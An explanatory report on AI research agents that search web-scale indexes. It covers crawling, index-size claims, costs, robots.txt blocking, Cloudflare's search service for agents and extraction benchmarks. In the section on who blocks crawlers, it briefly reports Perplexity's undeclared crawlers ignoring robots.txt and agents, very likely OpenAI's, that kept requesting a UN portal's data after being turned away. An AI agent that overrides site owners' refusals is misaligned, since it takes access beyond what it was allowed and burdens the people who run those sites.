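# AI agents that index and monitor the whole web, and how reliable they are

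## What web-scale research agents do and what "exabyte-scale" means

A research agent is a language model that plans searches, reads the results, and repeats until it can write an answer. It relies on older search technology. A crawler fetches web pages and follows their links to find more. These pages go into an index, which is a stored, searchable representation of them, and a ranking program orders the matches for each search. *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides web search into these three processes of crawling, indexing and ranking. A research agent counts as web-scale when the index it searches is meant to hold most of the public web, rather than a company's own files or a library of papers.

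The simplest index lists the pages that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. Newer indexes also store an embedding of each text, a list of numbers that a trained model produces to represent its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The usual measure of closeness for two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Scry's *Programmatic internet research*, the front page of a search service for agents, gives an example. The operator wrote three descriptions of Goodhart's law (once a measure becomes a target, people improve the number and neglect the thing it measured) without naming it, averaged their embeddings, and ranked 51,890 posts from the forum LessWrong by closeness to the average. The ranking excluded every post containing the word "Goodhart",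 so a search for the law's name would have found none of the results. The closest post, with a cosine of 0.701, was an article on specification gaming, where an AI system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but not the intent. The next was a report on teaching effectiveness.

A record is a structured entry, such as a company with its founding date, that a program extracts from one or more pages. Exa, a company that sells web search to developers of agents, shows records for three aerospace firms on its homepage: GE Aerospace (founded in 1892), RTX (2020) and Boeing (1916). The dates don't all mark the same kind of event. RTX's is the year a merger of much older companies created it, while GE Aerospace's is the year General Electric was founded, even though GE Aerospace became a stand-alone company under that name only in 2024. Both dates are defensible, but sorting the firms by them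 would not compare their ages consistently.

The agent works in a loop, which Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce to three actions. The agent can search, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets; fetch the content of the page at one address; or stop and write. It chooses each action based on the question and everything it has done and seen so far. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, divide the same work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report.

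Earlier systems searched once and let the model answer from the results. An agent searches in a loop, so its second query can use a name that turned up in the first result. *NEEDLE* (Gusev, Petri and Styskin), a benchmark from the search company Keenable, describes an agent verifying a deal between Samsung Biologics and PolyPeptide. Over 24 seconds, the agent picked up company names and a deal value from early results, searched both companies' websites and narrowed the range of publication dates. *NEEDLE* cites *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million logged search requests, as evidence of the same pattern, with queries seconds apart and words from one set of results used in the next query.

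### Three arrangements

Systems differ mainly in who owns the index and in what the agent may do with it.

Most agents query a search engine that belongs to somebody else. Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Search Wars*, from talks with builders and customers, that most organisations expect to rent search because keeping an index of the web is expensive. They work at a16z, a venture firm that has invested in Exa. Exa's chief executive, Bryk, writes in *10^18 > 10^100* that ChatGPT also relies on another company's search engine. Such an agent chooses its own queries and decides which pages to open and when to stop. But what those queries can find depends on ordinary engineering at another company, which the agent's developer can neither inspect nor repair.

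The developer may not even know who built the underlying search engine. Most companies that sell "AI search" only wrap an existing engine, according to a16z's *Exa is Building the Search Engine for the AI Era*. That claim favors Exa and its investor, but Gusev and colleagues found a way to test it. If two engines keep returning the same irrelevant pages, they probably share an index, whereas they could return the same correct pages simply because both are good. On their chart, Brave's results overlap 89% with those of You and 76% with those of Parallel, while Keenable's overlap between 2% and 8% with those of any other engine. Keenable sells a rival index, and Cui and colleagues describe Parallel as maintaining its own, so it remains unclear whether Parallel shares an index with Brave. An agent that confirms a fact in two search services may therefore be consulting the same index twice.

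Other agents query an index through search services built for them. These services return passages instead of links, because an agent can take in hundreds of passages, while a person using a search engine will click on only one or two links. Exa returns only the excerpts that answer the query, as it explains in *Web search, built for enterprise agents*. Microsoft engineers write that documents are no longer the primary unit of access in their own system, Web IQ, which searches a space of embeddings.

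Scry gives the agent more freedom than any of these. The agent reads the schema (a live description of the tables and their columns), picks a table and writes a query against it in a database language. Queries are read-only, with limits on time, memory and the number of rows returned. In one example, a query program starts from the monthly "Who is hiring" thread on the forum Hacker News and follows replies to replies until no new ones appear. It reached 417 items, up to nine levels deep, in about a third of a second. Doing this ten links at a time would be tedious. The agent decides what to compute as well as what to look for, but the one person who runs Scry, as an open alpha, chose beforehand which sources to collect, how to divide them into tables and which embeddings to make.

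Finally, an agent can build a table of its own. Exa's *Launch HN* described the method in 2025, when the company launched its product Websets. A customer asks for, for example, all startups in San Francisco that work on open-source developer tools and date from 2021 to 2025. The system runs dozens of embedding searches to collect candidates, and then agents check each candidate against the conditions. Exa (2026) extended this in June with Exa Agent, which splits a large task into subtasks, gives them to subagents, and charges between $0.012 and $1.00 a request depending on effort. Exa speaks of lists of "tens or hundreds of entities", which are useful but about nine orders of magnitude smaller than the underlying index. The agents check candidates autonomously, but they can only check what the searches return, so they miss any startup that none of the queries found.

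Maintaining such a table is less autonomous than building it. Scry's alerts, announced by its operator in *Show LW*, re-run a query daily or more often and send an email when the output changes. Exa's monitors run searches on a schedule and notify the customer's software, according to the listing *Exa Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*. In both cases, a person or an agent writes the condition once, and a timer triggers each later check.

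Crawling is ordinary engineering under all three arrangements. *Crawling 100M pages at Kagi*, by an engineer at the paid search engine Kagi, describes fetching over 100 million pages a month. The difficulties are deciding how much to spend, which pages to fetch again and when, and how to avoid burdening other people's websites. Some operators use trained models for parts of this work. The search companies Tavily and Valyu have models that estimate when a page needs another visit, so a shop's prices might be checked every hour and an old blog post never. Like an embedding model, such a model does the same kind of calculation for every page and doesn't follow a plan. Calling the whole pipeline "an agent" because it contains neural networks obscures where decisions are made.

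### What the exabyte measures

An exabyte is 10^18 bytes, or a million terabytes. Bryk estimates that the web has hundreds of billions of pages and totals "roughly an exabyte". That works out to between 1 and 10 megabytes a page. The text of a 1,000-token page takes up only about 4 kilobytes (a token is the unit of text that language models process, about four characters of English). So nearly all of that exabyte must be something other than text, presumably images, scripts and the like, though Bryk gives no breakdown.

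"Exabyte-scale" can therefore refer to quantities of very different sizes. The data at known web addresses may total an exabyte, if Bryk's estimate is right, but operators store less. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a crawl of the web about once a month, has archived just over 10 petabytes since 2008, according to its *About* page. That is about a hundredth of an exabyte. Scry held 500 terabytes, uncompressed, on 7 September 2026, or one two-thousandth of an exabyte.

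An operator could make the text of 100 billion pages searchable with less than a thousandth of an exabyte. At 4 kilobytes per page, the plain text takes up 400 terabytes. An embedding of 2,048 numbers at two bytes each, the format Scry uses, adds another 4 kilobytes for each text it represents, so one embedding per page would double the total. A model reads far less than this to answer one question, since even a thousand such pages are only 4 megabytes.

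Saying that an agent works "over an exabyte" is therefore accurate only in the very loose sense that some crawler has a list of addresses where an exabyte of data may be stored.

### Why the published index sizes do not rank

Operators seldom publish the size of their indexes in bytes. They publish counts instead, and Exa publishes two kinds. A tracked URL is an address the operator knows of, whether or not a crawler has fetched the page. A served document is a page that a query can return. In May 2026, Exa's crawlers tracked over 500 billion URLs, according to the company's *Announcing Series C*. On 17 August, when it began supplying search to the Firefox browser, Exa (2026) reported 1.4 trillion tracked URLs and 100 billion served documents. TrustList's *Exa 3.0* (2026), a software directory's entry on the launch, reported that by 19 October the company counted more than 2 trillion tracked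 URLs and still 100 billion served documents. Exa's own product page also gave 100 billion served documents in late November.

The number of tracked URLs quadrupled in five months, but the number a customer's query can reach did not visibly change between August and November. On the October figures, a query can reach about one in twenty tracked URLs. The rest may be duplicates, dead links and spam, or they may include pages somebody needs, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts. In November, Bryk still wrote of "500B+ webpages" in *Our vision*, which looks like the May count of URLs relabeled as webpages.

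Keenable launched on 25 August 2026 with an independent index of more than 100 billion documents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Agentic web search infrastructure startup Keenable raises $26M* (2026). Keenable's *Web Search Infrastructure for AI Labs and Agents* gives the same count. The site of the company's research tool ranked Keenable's index first, 25% larger than Exa's 80 billion documents and at least two and a half times the size of Brave's 40 billion webpages, with a note that the definitions were not identical. On 26 August, Keenable's *The Exa comparison rested on one homepage claim* (2026) retracted the ranking because it had depended on an outdated number from one page. Exa's homepage had changed its figure from 80 to 100 billion, and the public figures did not establish which index was larger. The tool went through 932 pages in two and a half minutes for this follow-up, and the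 answer depended on four pages on Exa's website.

Scry measures its size in rows. On 18 September 2026 it held about 416 billion, of which agents could query about 161 billion, or 39%. The operator opens part of the remainder to people only after reviewing their purpose. A row can be a single Reddit comment or one observation of a Reddit post, so a post captured twice fills two rows. For Reddit, at least, the operator can work out how complete the collection is, because post numbers come from one counter. The total held had grown by 37 billion rows, or 9% of the total, in the preceding 24 hours, counting both new and old material, so Scry's place in a ranking by size would depend on the day the ranking was made.

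| Operator | Published count | Unit | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | over 500 billion | URLs tracked | May 2026 | Exa |
| Exa | 1.4 trillion; 100 billion | URLs; documents | 17 August 2026 | Exa |
| Exa | over 2 trillion; 100 billion | URLs tracked; pages served | 19 October 2026 | TrustList |
| Keenable | over 100 billion | documents | August 2026 | SiliconANGLE |
| Brave | over 40 billion | webpages | 2026 | Keenable |
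| Scry | 416 billion; 161 billion | rows held; rows queryable | 18 September 2026 | Scry |
| Common Crawl | over 2 billion | pages in each crawl | undated | Common Crawl |

Comparing these totals would require knowing how many rows make a document, how many addresses lead to the same page, and whether a press release on fifty websites counts once or fifty times. The operators publish none of this in a comparable form, and no outside body audits the totals. Even a common unit wouldn't settle much, because a count doesn't measure which pages an index holds or how it ranks them. Exa and Keenable both report 100 billion documents, but on Keenable's measurements they return mostly different results for the same queries, so either the indexes hold different pages or they rank the same pages very differently. Size may also matter less than it appears to. Scry's operator reports that an agent using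 Scry, whose corpus is less than half the size of Common Crawl, got 71.8% of the questions in a Google benchmark fully right.

### What it would cost to read everything

Suppose a model reads text at $0.10 per million tokens. The text of 100 billion pages at 1,000 tokens each is 10^14 tokens, which would cost $10 million to read. An exabyte at 4 bytes per token is 10^18 / 4 = 2.5 × 10^17 tokens, which would cost $25 billion. The $25 billion figure is close to meaningless because most of the exabyte isn't text, so the $10 million figure is the better estimate. Both scale with the price per token, so at $1 per million tokens the text would cost $100 million.

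The $0.10 per million tokens is an assumption, and prices per question are a better guide to what agents spend in practice. In August, OpenRouter (2026), a service that sells access to many companies' models, compared research agents on 745 questions. The most accurate combination, Claude Opus 5 with Parallel's search, got 77.0% right at $3.32 a question. GPT-5.6 Luna with Perplexity's search got 73.0% right at $0.10 a question. If the whole $3.32 had gone on reading at the assumed price, it would have bought 33 million tokens, or about 33,000 pages, which is one page in three million from an index of 100 billion. The cheaper agent could have read 1,000 pages, or one in 100 million. Both agents must have read fewer pages than this, because the money also pays for searching and writing, and a frontier model almost certainly costs more per token than the assumed price.

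Exa, which reached a valuation of $2.2 billion in May 2026, could afford to spend $10 million to have a cheap model read every page it serves once. This would have some value, but the model would have to read the pages before anyone had asked a question, so it could extract only what the operator thought to ask for in advance. It would also have to keep reading as pages change. Exa crawls billions of documents a day, and reading three billion a day would cost about $110 million a year, at 1,000 tokens each and the same assumed price. Reading the whole index again for every question would be unaffordable at any of these prices.

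Exa's cheapest search, by contrast, costs $4 per 1,000 requests (Sutter, 2026, *Exa 3.0 Search API Tops Perplexity, Brave and Parallel on 8 Benchmarks*). For 0.4 cents, the customer gets a selection from 100 billion pages, which is 2.5 billion times cheaper than having a model read them all. Exa can charge so little because its system processes each page in advance, with small models and simple programs, and only compares numbers at query time.

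Across all customers, Exa passes up to 25 trillion tokens of excerpts to models each week. At that rate, four weeks of excerpts contain as many tokens as the full text of the index, though no doubt many come from the same popular pages. For any single question, the model receives only a small part of the index, and often only a small part of each page, because Exa's excerpts cut up to 94% of the tokens. If the cut removes the sentence that says a figure is provisional, the model has no sign that anything is missing unless it fetches the page. Models often answer from snippets without opening the source, which Yu and colleagues call "surface-level skimming".

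A better language model therefore helps only with the pages that reach it. A page can drop out earlier because no crawler fetched it, a program extracted the menu instead of the article, its embedding was far from the query's, or it was ranked 400th. The steps that filter out pages use little compute per page and cover all 100 billion pages, mostly before anyone asks the question, and the reliability of the answer depends on them.

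## Choosing what to collect and getting access to it

What an index leaves out depends first on how its operator runs the crawl, and then on which sites let the crawler in.

### How a crawl proceeds

The operator starts by putting a list of addresses in a queue, usually the homepages of known sites and addresses found in an earlier crawl. The crawler repeatedly takes an address from the queue, fetches the page, extracts its links and adds any new addresses to the queue. Fathima's guide for the search vendor Firecrawl, *What Is a Web Index?*, lists four ways for a new page to enter the queue: a link from a page the crawler already visits, a link from another site, an entry in a sitemap (a list of addresses that the site's owner publishes for crawlers), or a submission by hand. Crawlers usually don't reach a page that has none of these.

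The queue grows much faster than the crawler can work through it, because a single page may contain dozens of links. At 100 million pages a month, Kagi's crawler would need 83 years to fetch 100 billion pages once. Operators therefore score each address before fetching it, using signals such as how many other pages link to it and how good the site's other pages were. An address with a low score may never be fetched. Revisiting known pages takes up the same crawling capacity.

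The crawler must also limit its requests to each site, since a small server can't answer thousands of them at once. Some owners specify a pause between requests. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) includes a sample file that sets the pause at 30 seconds. At that rate a crawler gets 2,880 pages a day, so a site with a million pages takes 347 days, and buying more machines doesn't shorten that. Bing's and Yandex's crawlers respect such a pause, according to Fathima, while Google's ignores it and sets its own pace, based on how much crawling the site can handle and how much Google wants its pages.

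Because the queue never empties, the operator has to decide when to stop. Common limits are a maximum number of pages per site, a maximum number of links away from the homepage, or a fixed amount of money. Google's crawler also stops reading a page after 2 megabytes. It makes sense to leave a site when new fetches return mostly text already in the index, but this doesn't show how many pages the crawler missed because no link led to them. Estimating that number requires separate methods.

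### Why the web has no total size

An events calendar with a "next month" link can keep a crawler busy indefinitely, because the server builds a valid page for any month a visitor requests. A shop with 20 on/off filters has 2^20, or about a million, addresses for what may be a few hundred products, and five ways of sorting the results raise that to about five million. The crawler can't reliably tell from an address whether the page contains anything new.

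There is no upper limit on the number of valid addresses, and the number of pages worth keeping depends on what the operator counts as new. This may explain much of the gap between the 2 trillion URLs Exa tracks and the 100 billion documents it serves. Fathima puts Google's index at roughly 400 billion documents out of more than a trillion known URLs. A claim to cover 90% of "the web" is meaningless unless someone defines the total.

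Other material is finite, but a crawler that only follows links can't reach it. A court database may return a judgment only after the visitor types a case number into a form. Social networks keep posts behind logins, and many newspapers charge for access. On some pages a script fills in the text after the page has loaded, so the crawler has to run a browser to read it. Fathima cites measurements by the firm Onely in which Google took nine times as long to process pages that rely on scripts. Google followed links inserted by scripts after a median of 52 hours, compared with 25 for ordinary links. Text that appears only when a reader opens a tab or keeps scrolling may never enter the index.

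### A broad crawl or a selected one

When Asplund interviewed Bryk in 2024 for *Will Bryk, CEO of Exa, on building search for AI agents*, Exa crawled only the highest-quality part of the web it could identify. Bryk estimated that a few billion pages hold most of what anyone cares about, since there are maybe 50 million companies, 1 to 2 billion people online, 200 million research papers and a few hundred million news articles. He thought it better to exclude most of the rest, because spam in a model's input makes its answers worse. One sign of quality was whether a page was the kind of thing people share.

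This count allows about one page for each company or person. It leaves out product pages, job adverts and old press releases, which are often what a research question is about. Bryk argued that a startup shouldn't begin by trying to be comprehensive, though Exa wanted to get there in the long run. Its index has since grown to dozens of times the few billion pages in that count.

NewsCatcher, which sells a slow search service meant to find everything, argues that agents need every relevant page. In March 2026 it asked Claude Opus 4.6, with ordinary web search, for the past week's mergers and acquisitions in the AI industry. Claude found 3 deals. A deep research run found 16, and Claude using NewsCatcher's tool, which went through 3,561 pages, found 82. This is weak evidence about crawling, because Claude's ordinary search consisted of six very similar queries that returned about 60 results,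 so it could have missed most of the deals even with a perfect index. NewsCatcher also offers no outside check of the 82 deals.

NewsCatcher's examples support broad collection better than its test does. A local government publishes a zoning approval, or a transport authority posts a new bus route. Hardly anyone shares or links to such pages, so a crawler that favors popular pages will tend to skip them, and nobody knows they matter until a property investor asks about one zip code. An operator can't search pages it never fetched, but it can filter a broad collection later by giving each page a quality score and dropping the bad ones at search time, an option Bryk also mentions. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since plain text takes up so little space. For questions that need a complete list, it seems better to collect broadly and rank strictly. When hundreds of good pages answer a question,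 though, collecting selectively loses very little and leaves more of the budget for keeping those pages current.

Selection also affects which languages and regions the index covers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 50.5% of the million most visited websites were mainly in English, followed by Japanese (6.2%) and Spanish (6.0%). FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl that many developers use for training, keeps only English, so an operator who started from it would lose about half of those sites regardless of their quality. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also cite earlier research in which filters against "undesirable" content removed a disproportionate amount of text from and about minorities. Selecting by shares or links probably has a similar effect, because even an accurate page, such as a village council's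 notice in Basque, may have few readers who could share it.

Common Crawl doesn't try to curate, and a sample of it resembled the million heavily visited sites it was compared with in language and subject, except that it had less adult material and more pages in German. That comparison doesn't measure how well a broad crawl covers small sites. A broad crawl is also likely to be shallow. If the operator collects a fixed number of pages, covering many more sites means collecting fewer pages from each, so the index may hold the front page of a national archive but hardly any of its records.

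### Who blocks crawlers

Both kinds of crawl miss sites that refuse them. Owners usually refuse through robots.txt, a text file at the root of a site that lists which crawlers may fetch which paths. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under the standard for these files, the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The crawler's operator decides whether to respect them.

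The rules in a robots.txt file are easy to get wrong. When a group of rules names a crawler, that crawler follows only that group and ignores the general rules. If a site owner closes /drafts/ to all crawlers, then adds a group that closes only /images/ to GPTBot, one of OpenAI's crawlers, the new group opens /drafts/ to GPTBot. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, told publishers in January 2026 that their files contained many typos and misconfigurations.

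The large AI companies use different crawler names for different purposes. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot builds a search index, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's request requires it. Research agents depend on search and live fetching, and site owners block crawlers for these purposes less often than training crawlers. Several counts from 2025 and 2026 measure the difference. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 startups, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read those of the million most visited sites. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, covers about 500 publishers. Tobitt reports on a count of almost 100 leading UK and US news sites by the digital PR platform Buzzstream.

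| Sites | Date | Block training crawlers | Block search or live fetching | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 569 startups | October 2026 | 3.2% (any of seven) | 0.5% (any of three) | Mehri and colleagues |
| Top million | August–September 2025 | 10.6% (GPTBot) | 6.5% (ChatGPT-User) | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| About 500 publishers | 2026 | 38.1% (GPTBot) | 20.0% (OAI-SearchBot) | IPTC |
| Almost 100 top news sites | January 2026 | 79% (any of six) | 71% (any of four) | Tobitt |

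The rows count different things, but that doesn't explain such large differences between them. Young software companies want people to find them and almost never block AI crawlers, while most large news publishers do. Publishers tend to block either no AI crawlers or many. About half of IPTC's publishers block none, and about a quarter block more than 20 of the 63 on its list.

Estimates of how many sites block AI crawlers can differ several-fold depending on what counts as blocking. *State of Web Access 2026*, a report by Zyte, which sells web scraping, found that 64% of newspaper sites and 30% of retail sites had a rule against at least one AI crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4.0% of shopping sites blocked GPTBot. The samples differ, but much of the gap between the two retail figures probably comes from Zyte counting any rule against any AI crawler, not just blocks on GPTBot.

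News sites that block AI crawlers are, on average, more reliable than those that don't. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file fully blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap for GPTBot, which was blocked by 55.4% of outlets with high factual reporting and 3.7% of those with low factual reporting. Both studies took their ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, so their findings are not fully independent. Even so, an operator who obeys robots.txt and uses a well-known crawler name can collect a larger share of the unreliable news sites than of the reliable ones.

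It is unclear how far this applies to the independent indexes. IPTC's list of 63 includes no crawler from Exa, Keenable or Brave, and site owners who block crawlers by name will miss any they haven't heard of. A small search company can therefore obey every robots.txt file and still fetch pages whose publishers block OpenAI.

Some owners go further and have their servers refuse automated visitors. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular sites with four configurations of automated browser. One was blocked on 15% of the sites and the others on 7%. The rate depended heavily on the company that delivers a site's pages. It was 37% for Cloudflare and 26% for Akamai, but between 0% and 16% for providers that don't turn on bot detection by default. These losses fall on the same providers' customers each time, so a larger crawl won't average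 them out.

Crawlers vary in how well they comply with robots.txt. In two 2025 studies cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. One of the studies, by Liu et al. (2025), ran tests on sites the researchers controlled. The same year, according to Fathima, Cloudflare documented undeclared crawlers from Perplexity that ignored robots.txt. Riley (2026) reported that in September 2026 a researcher linked more than 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to agents that were very likely OpenAI's and that kept requesting data after the portal had turned some requests away.

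### Owners' reasons and the index builders' replies

Site owners mainly complain that they get almost nothing back. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who directs search optimization at The Telegraph, told Buzzstream that there is "almost no value exchange". Search engines used to send visitors in return for crawling. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare's figures from mid-2025: Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back, OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures probably include a lot of crawling for training, which sends no visitors, so AI search likely sends back more visitors per page crawled than these figures suggest.

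Crawling also costs site owners money. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy writes for Cloudflare that more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots fetches pages that haven't changed. But Conroy admits that owners who block AI crawlers become hard to find. Katsur wants publishers to act together and block them anyway, even if only for 72 hours, arguing that no market will form for something people can take for free.

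Some index builders have responded by agreeing to rules or offering payment. Cloudflare now sells agent developers web search from Exa, Ceramic and Linkup, all of which have committed to its standards for verified crawlers. These require bots to be open about their identity and purpose and to respect site owners' choices. Ceramic will pay participating publishers when their pages appear in its results, and You.com lets agents buy individual pieces of premium content. Both schemes run through Cloudflare, which calls them experiments. Bryk said in the 2024 interview that he found the closing of the web more sad than worrying. He thought a large part would always stay open, and that search companies could reach the rest through partnerships or leave it to specialized tools. According to Katsur, Google, Microsoft and Meta joined a working group on a shared payment system, but OpenAI, Anthropic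 and Perplexity didn't respond.

Private licenses make access depend on which company runs the crawler. In 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found six newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and Le Monde, that let in OpenAI's crawlers and explicitly refused others. An agent that uses OpenAI's index might read articles that a rival's agent can't. These arrangements are hard to track from outside. Months later, Buzzstream found the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post blocking every AI crawler it checked, including OpenAI's. Either the papers changed their files or the two research teams interpreted them differently.

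By Conroy's figure, more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, so its defaults matter. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training bots and agents acting for a user from pages with ads on newly added domains (Cloudflare, 2026). The block does not apply to search crawlers, so an agent may receive an excerpt from a search index but be unable to open the page to check it.

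### Asking the site instead of crawling it

Cloudflare's *An AI Index for all our customers* (2025) announced an alternative to crawling. Each participating site would get an index that its owner would control and could charge for. AI companies could subscribe to a site and receive its changes instead of repeatedly fetching its pages. Cloudflare also planned to pool the sites into an Open Index, so that a single query could search all of them.

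Search for Agents, which launched in beta on 25 November 2026, offers a simpler version of this to any Cloudflare customer. The site's owner turns it on with a single switch (Abdullahi, 2026, *Cloudflare Launches Search for Agents Beta*), and Cloudflare crawls the site, builds an index and opens a search address on the site's own domain. Cloudflare's *Introducing Search for Agents* (2026) contains hidden instructions for visiting agents to use this search "instead of crawling individual pages". The search combines keywords with embeddings and returns passages, links to their pages and relevance scores (GeekRadar, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI agents a search address on the sites they visit*), and the agent's own model writes the answer.

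This spares both sides a lot of fetching and gives the agent a route the owner has approved. But the agent has to know which site to query. To list every new zoning approval in a country, it would have to find and query thousands of local governments, most of which may not offer the service. Cloudflare finds pages through links and sitemaps, like any other crawler, so it will miss pages that have neither. It also leaves out subdomains unless the owner adds them, so a company's manuals may be missing if they are on one. The owner can exclude anything else, and the agent couldn't tell. The index refreshes every 24 hours by default, so a correction can take a while to appear.

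### The closing of Google's and Microsoft's interfaces

Developers who don't want to crawl the web themselves have fewer search indexes to rent. On 11 August 2025, Microsoft retired the Bing Search APIs, which let other companies' programs query Bing. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, had used them, according to Neowin's *Microsoft pulls plug on Bing Search APIs*. Microsoft directed customers to a service that supplies Bing results to agents on its own cloud. That service costs 40% to 483% more, according to PPC Land (2025).

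Google is doing much the same. Google's *Custom Search JSON API* documentation says that the service no longer accepts new customers and ends for existing ones on 1 January 2027. After that date, Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* offers a free search of up to 50 domains that the customer names in advance. That works for a shop's search box but not for an agent that doesn't yet know which sites have the answer.

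Google will still sell access to its entire index, but developers have to fill in a form and wait for a quote. heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports that Google publishes no prices for this, whereas its earlier paid service cost around $5 per 1,000 requests. The article predicts that the change will most affect niche search engines, educational institutions and non-profits. Exa's cheapest search costs slightly less than Google's old price, so these customers can still afford to search the web. But Exa's index is about a quarter the size of Google's, if Fathima's figure is right.

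## Turning pages into searchable records

After a crawler fetches a page, other programs turn it into text, passages, embeddings and records, and each conversion can drop or change something. Suppose a town council publishes a monthly page with a table of building permits. One row records that on 12 March 2026 the council approved 40 flats at 8 Mill Lane for a builder called Harbour Homes. If someone later asks an agent which builders got permission for more than 30 homes that spring, the answer will include Harbour Homes only if every conversion preserves that row.

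### How exa-d organizes the work

Exa processes its pages with an in-house framework that Yuan and Sridhar (2026) describe in *exa-d*. The framework treats the index as a very large table with typed columns. Base columns hold what the crawler collected, and all other columns are derived. For each derived column, an engineer declares which columns it depends on and which function computes it, much as a spreadsheet formula refers to other cells. For example, one function turns the text "dog eats bone" into the token numbers [482, 9104, 512], and an embedding model turns those into an embedding.

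These declarations form a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each column to the columns computed from it. exa-d sorts the graph so that each column is computed after the columns it depends on. To add a field, such as the date of a permit, an engineer adds one node and its arrows instead of writing a new pipeline.

Exa stores the table in fragments, which are groups of rows, and can write or delete one column of one fragment without rewriting the rest. Each fragment's metadata lists the columns it has. exa-d compares this list with the ideal state, in which every column is full, and computes only what is missing or invalid. A new page lacks all its derived fields, and after a change of embedding model every page lacks the new embedding, so the same code handles both cases. If a job crashes halfway, the next run fills the remaining gaps.

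This rule saves a lot of computing, but it doesn't detect wrong values. In one of Yuan and Sridhar's examples, a fragment has A = 4, B = 8, C = 93 and D = 284. Under their formulas (B = 2A, C = 3A, D = −B), C should be 12 and D should be −8. No column is missing, so exa-d would leave the fragment alone until somebody noticed the error and marked the values invalid. The type checks catch a number where text belongs, but not a cookie notice stored in place of the council's table, because both are text.

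### From page to text

A fetch can succeed technically but return nothing useful, usually because a script fills in the page later. *WebCode* (Ahn, Cammany and Sridhar, 2026) tested several services on 250 addresses, and Claude's fetching tool returned empty content for 12% of them. For a page of Apple's documentation, it returned only a notice that the page needed JavaScript. The model still answered the question correctly from memory, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the tool retrieved the page.

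This kind of loss is easier to find in the stored text, because failed fetches tend to leave texts that are very short or identical across many addresses. *CMASS* (2026) examined the duplicates in ClimbMix, a collection of web text, and found that the largest groups were overwhelmingly extraction failures and website boilerplate. The largest group was copies of a widget from a research portal with its title field empty.

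After a page is downloaded, an extractor removes the menus, adverts and footers and keeps the main content. Most extractors use hand-written rules. For example, a rule may treat a block with many links and few ordinary words as a likely menu, but a table of permits can look much the same and be removed by mistake.

Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) compared three widely used extractors on pages with tables in *Beyond a Single Extractor*. jusText generally removed the tables, Trafilatura sometimes lost the contents of cells, and Resiliparse sometimes merged columns. To measure the effect, they trained language models on each version of the pages and tested the models with questions about tables. Models trained on Resiliparse's text scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for Trafilatura's and 1.6 for jusText's. Merged columns are the more dangerous failure for the Mill Lane row, because the application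 date might end up where the approval date should be without anything looking missing.

The choice of extractor also affects which pages are kept. Li and colleagues put the output of all three extractors through the same quality filters, and only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one extractor. The filters were strict because they were selecting training data, so a search index would probably lose fewer pages. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 1.88 billion captures of German university pages and lost 58% of them because extraction failed or the text was shorter than 300 characters. That figure doesn't separate worthless pages from useful ones that the extractor couldn't read.

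### Tests of extraction

WebCode also scored the text that each service extracted. Exa rendered the 250 pages in a browser and gave screenshots and page code to a multimodal model, which wrote a reference version of each page. A language model then graded each service's text on completeness (all the content and nothing extra), accuracy (numbers, names and code match the source) and structure (headings, lists and tables are kept). Exa scored 82.8 out of 100 for completeness, 89.3 for accuracy and 81.8 for structure. On the same measures, Parallel scored 74.2, 89.2 and 80.8, and Claude's tool scored 59.8, 81.1 and 75.1. The empty pages presumably lowered Claude's scores.

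Exa sells the service that ranked first in its own test. It also chose the pages, which came from simulated searches by coding agents, and defined good content as whatever helps a model answer a coding question. Exa and Parallel have practically equal accuracy scores, so Exa's lead over Parallel is mostly in completeness. The results are weak evidence of how well these services handle shop or council websites.

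Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, covers a wider range. The benchmark has 2,008 pages from 1,613 domains, and Foley ran 13 extractors on it. Claude drafted the reference texts and reviewed them in four passes, and one person checked the changes. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of extracted words that belong to the main content) and recall R (the share of the main content's words that the extractor kept) as 2PR / (P + R). The scores by page type for three of the extractors, on the 1,497 pages that Foley set aside for development, were:

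| Page type | rs-trafilatura | MinerU-HTML | Trafilatura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.924 |
| Documentation | 0.931 | 0.838 | 0.888 |
| Service page | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.751 |
| Forum | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.575 |
| Product collection | 0.713 | 0.506 | 0.518 |
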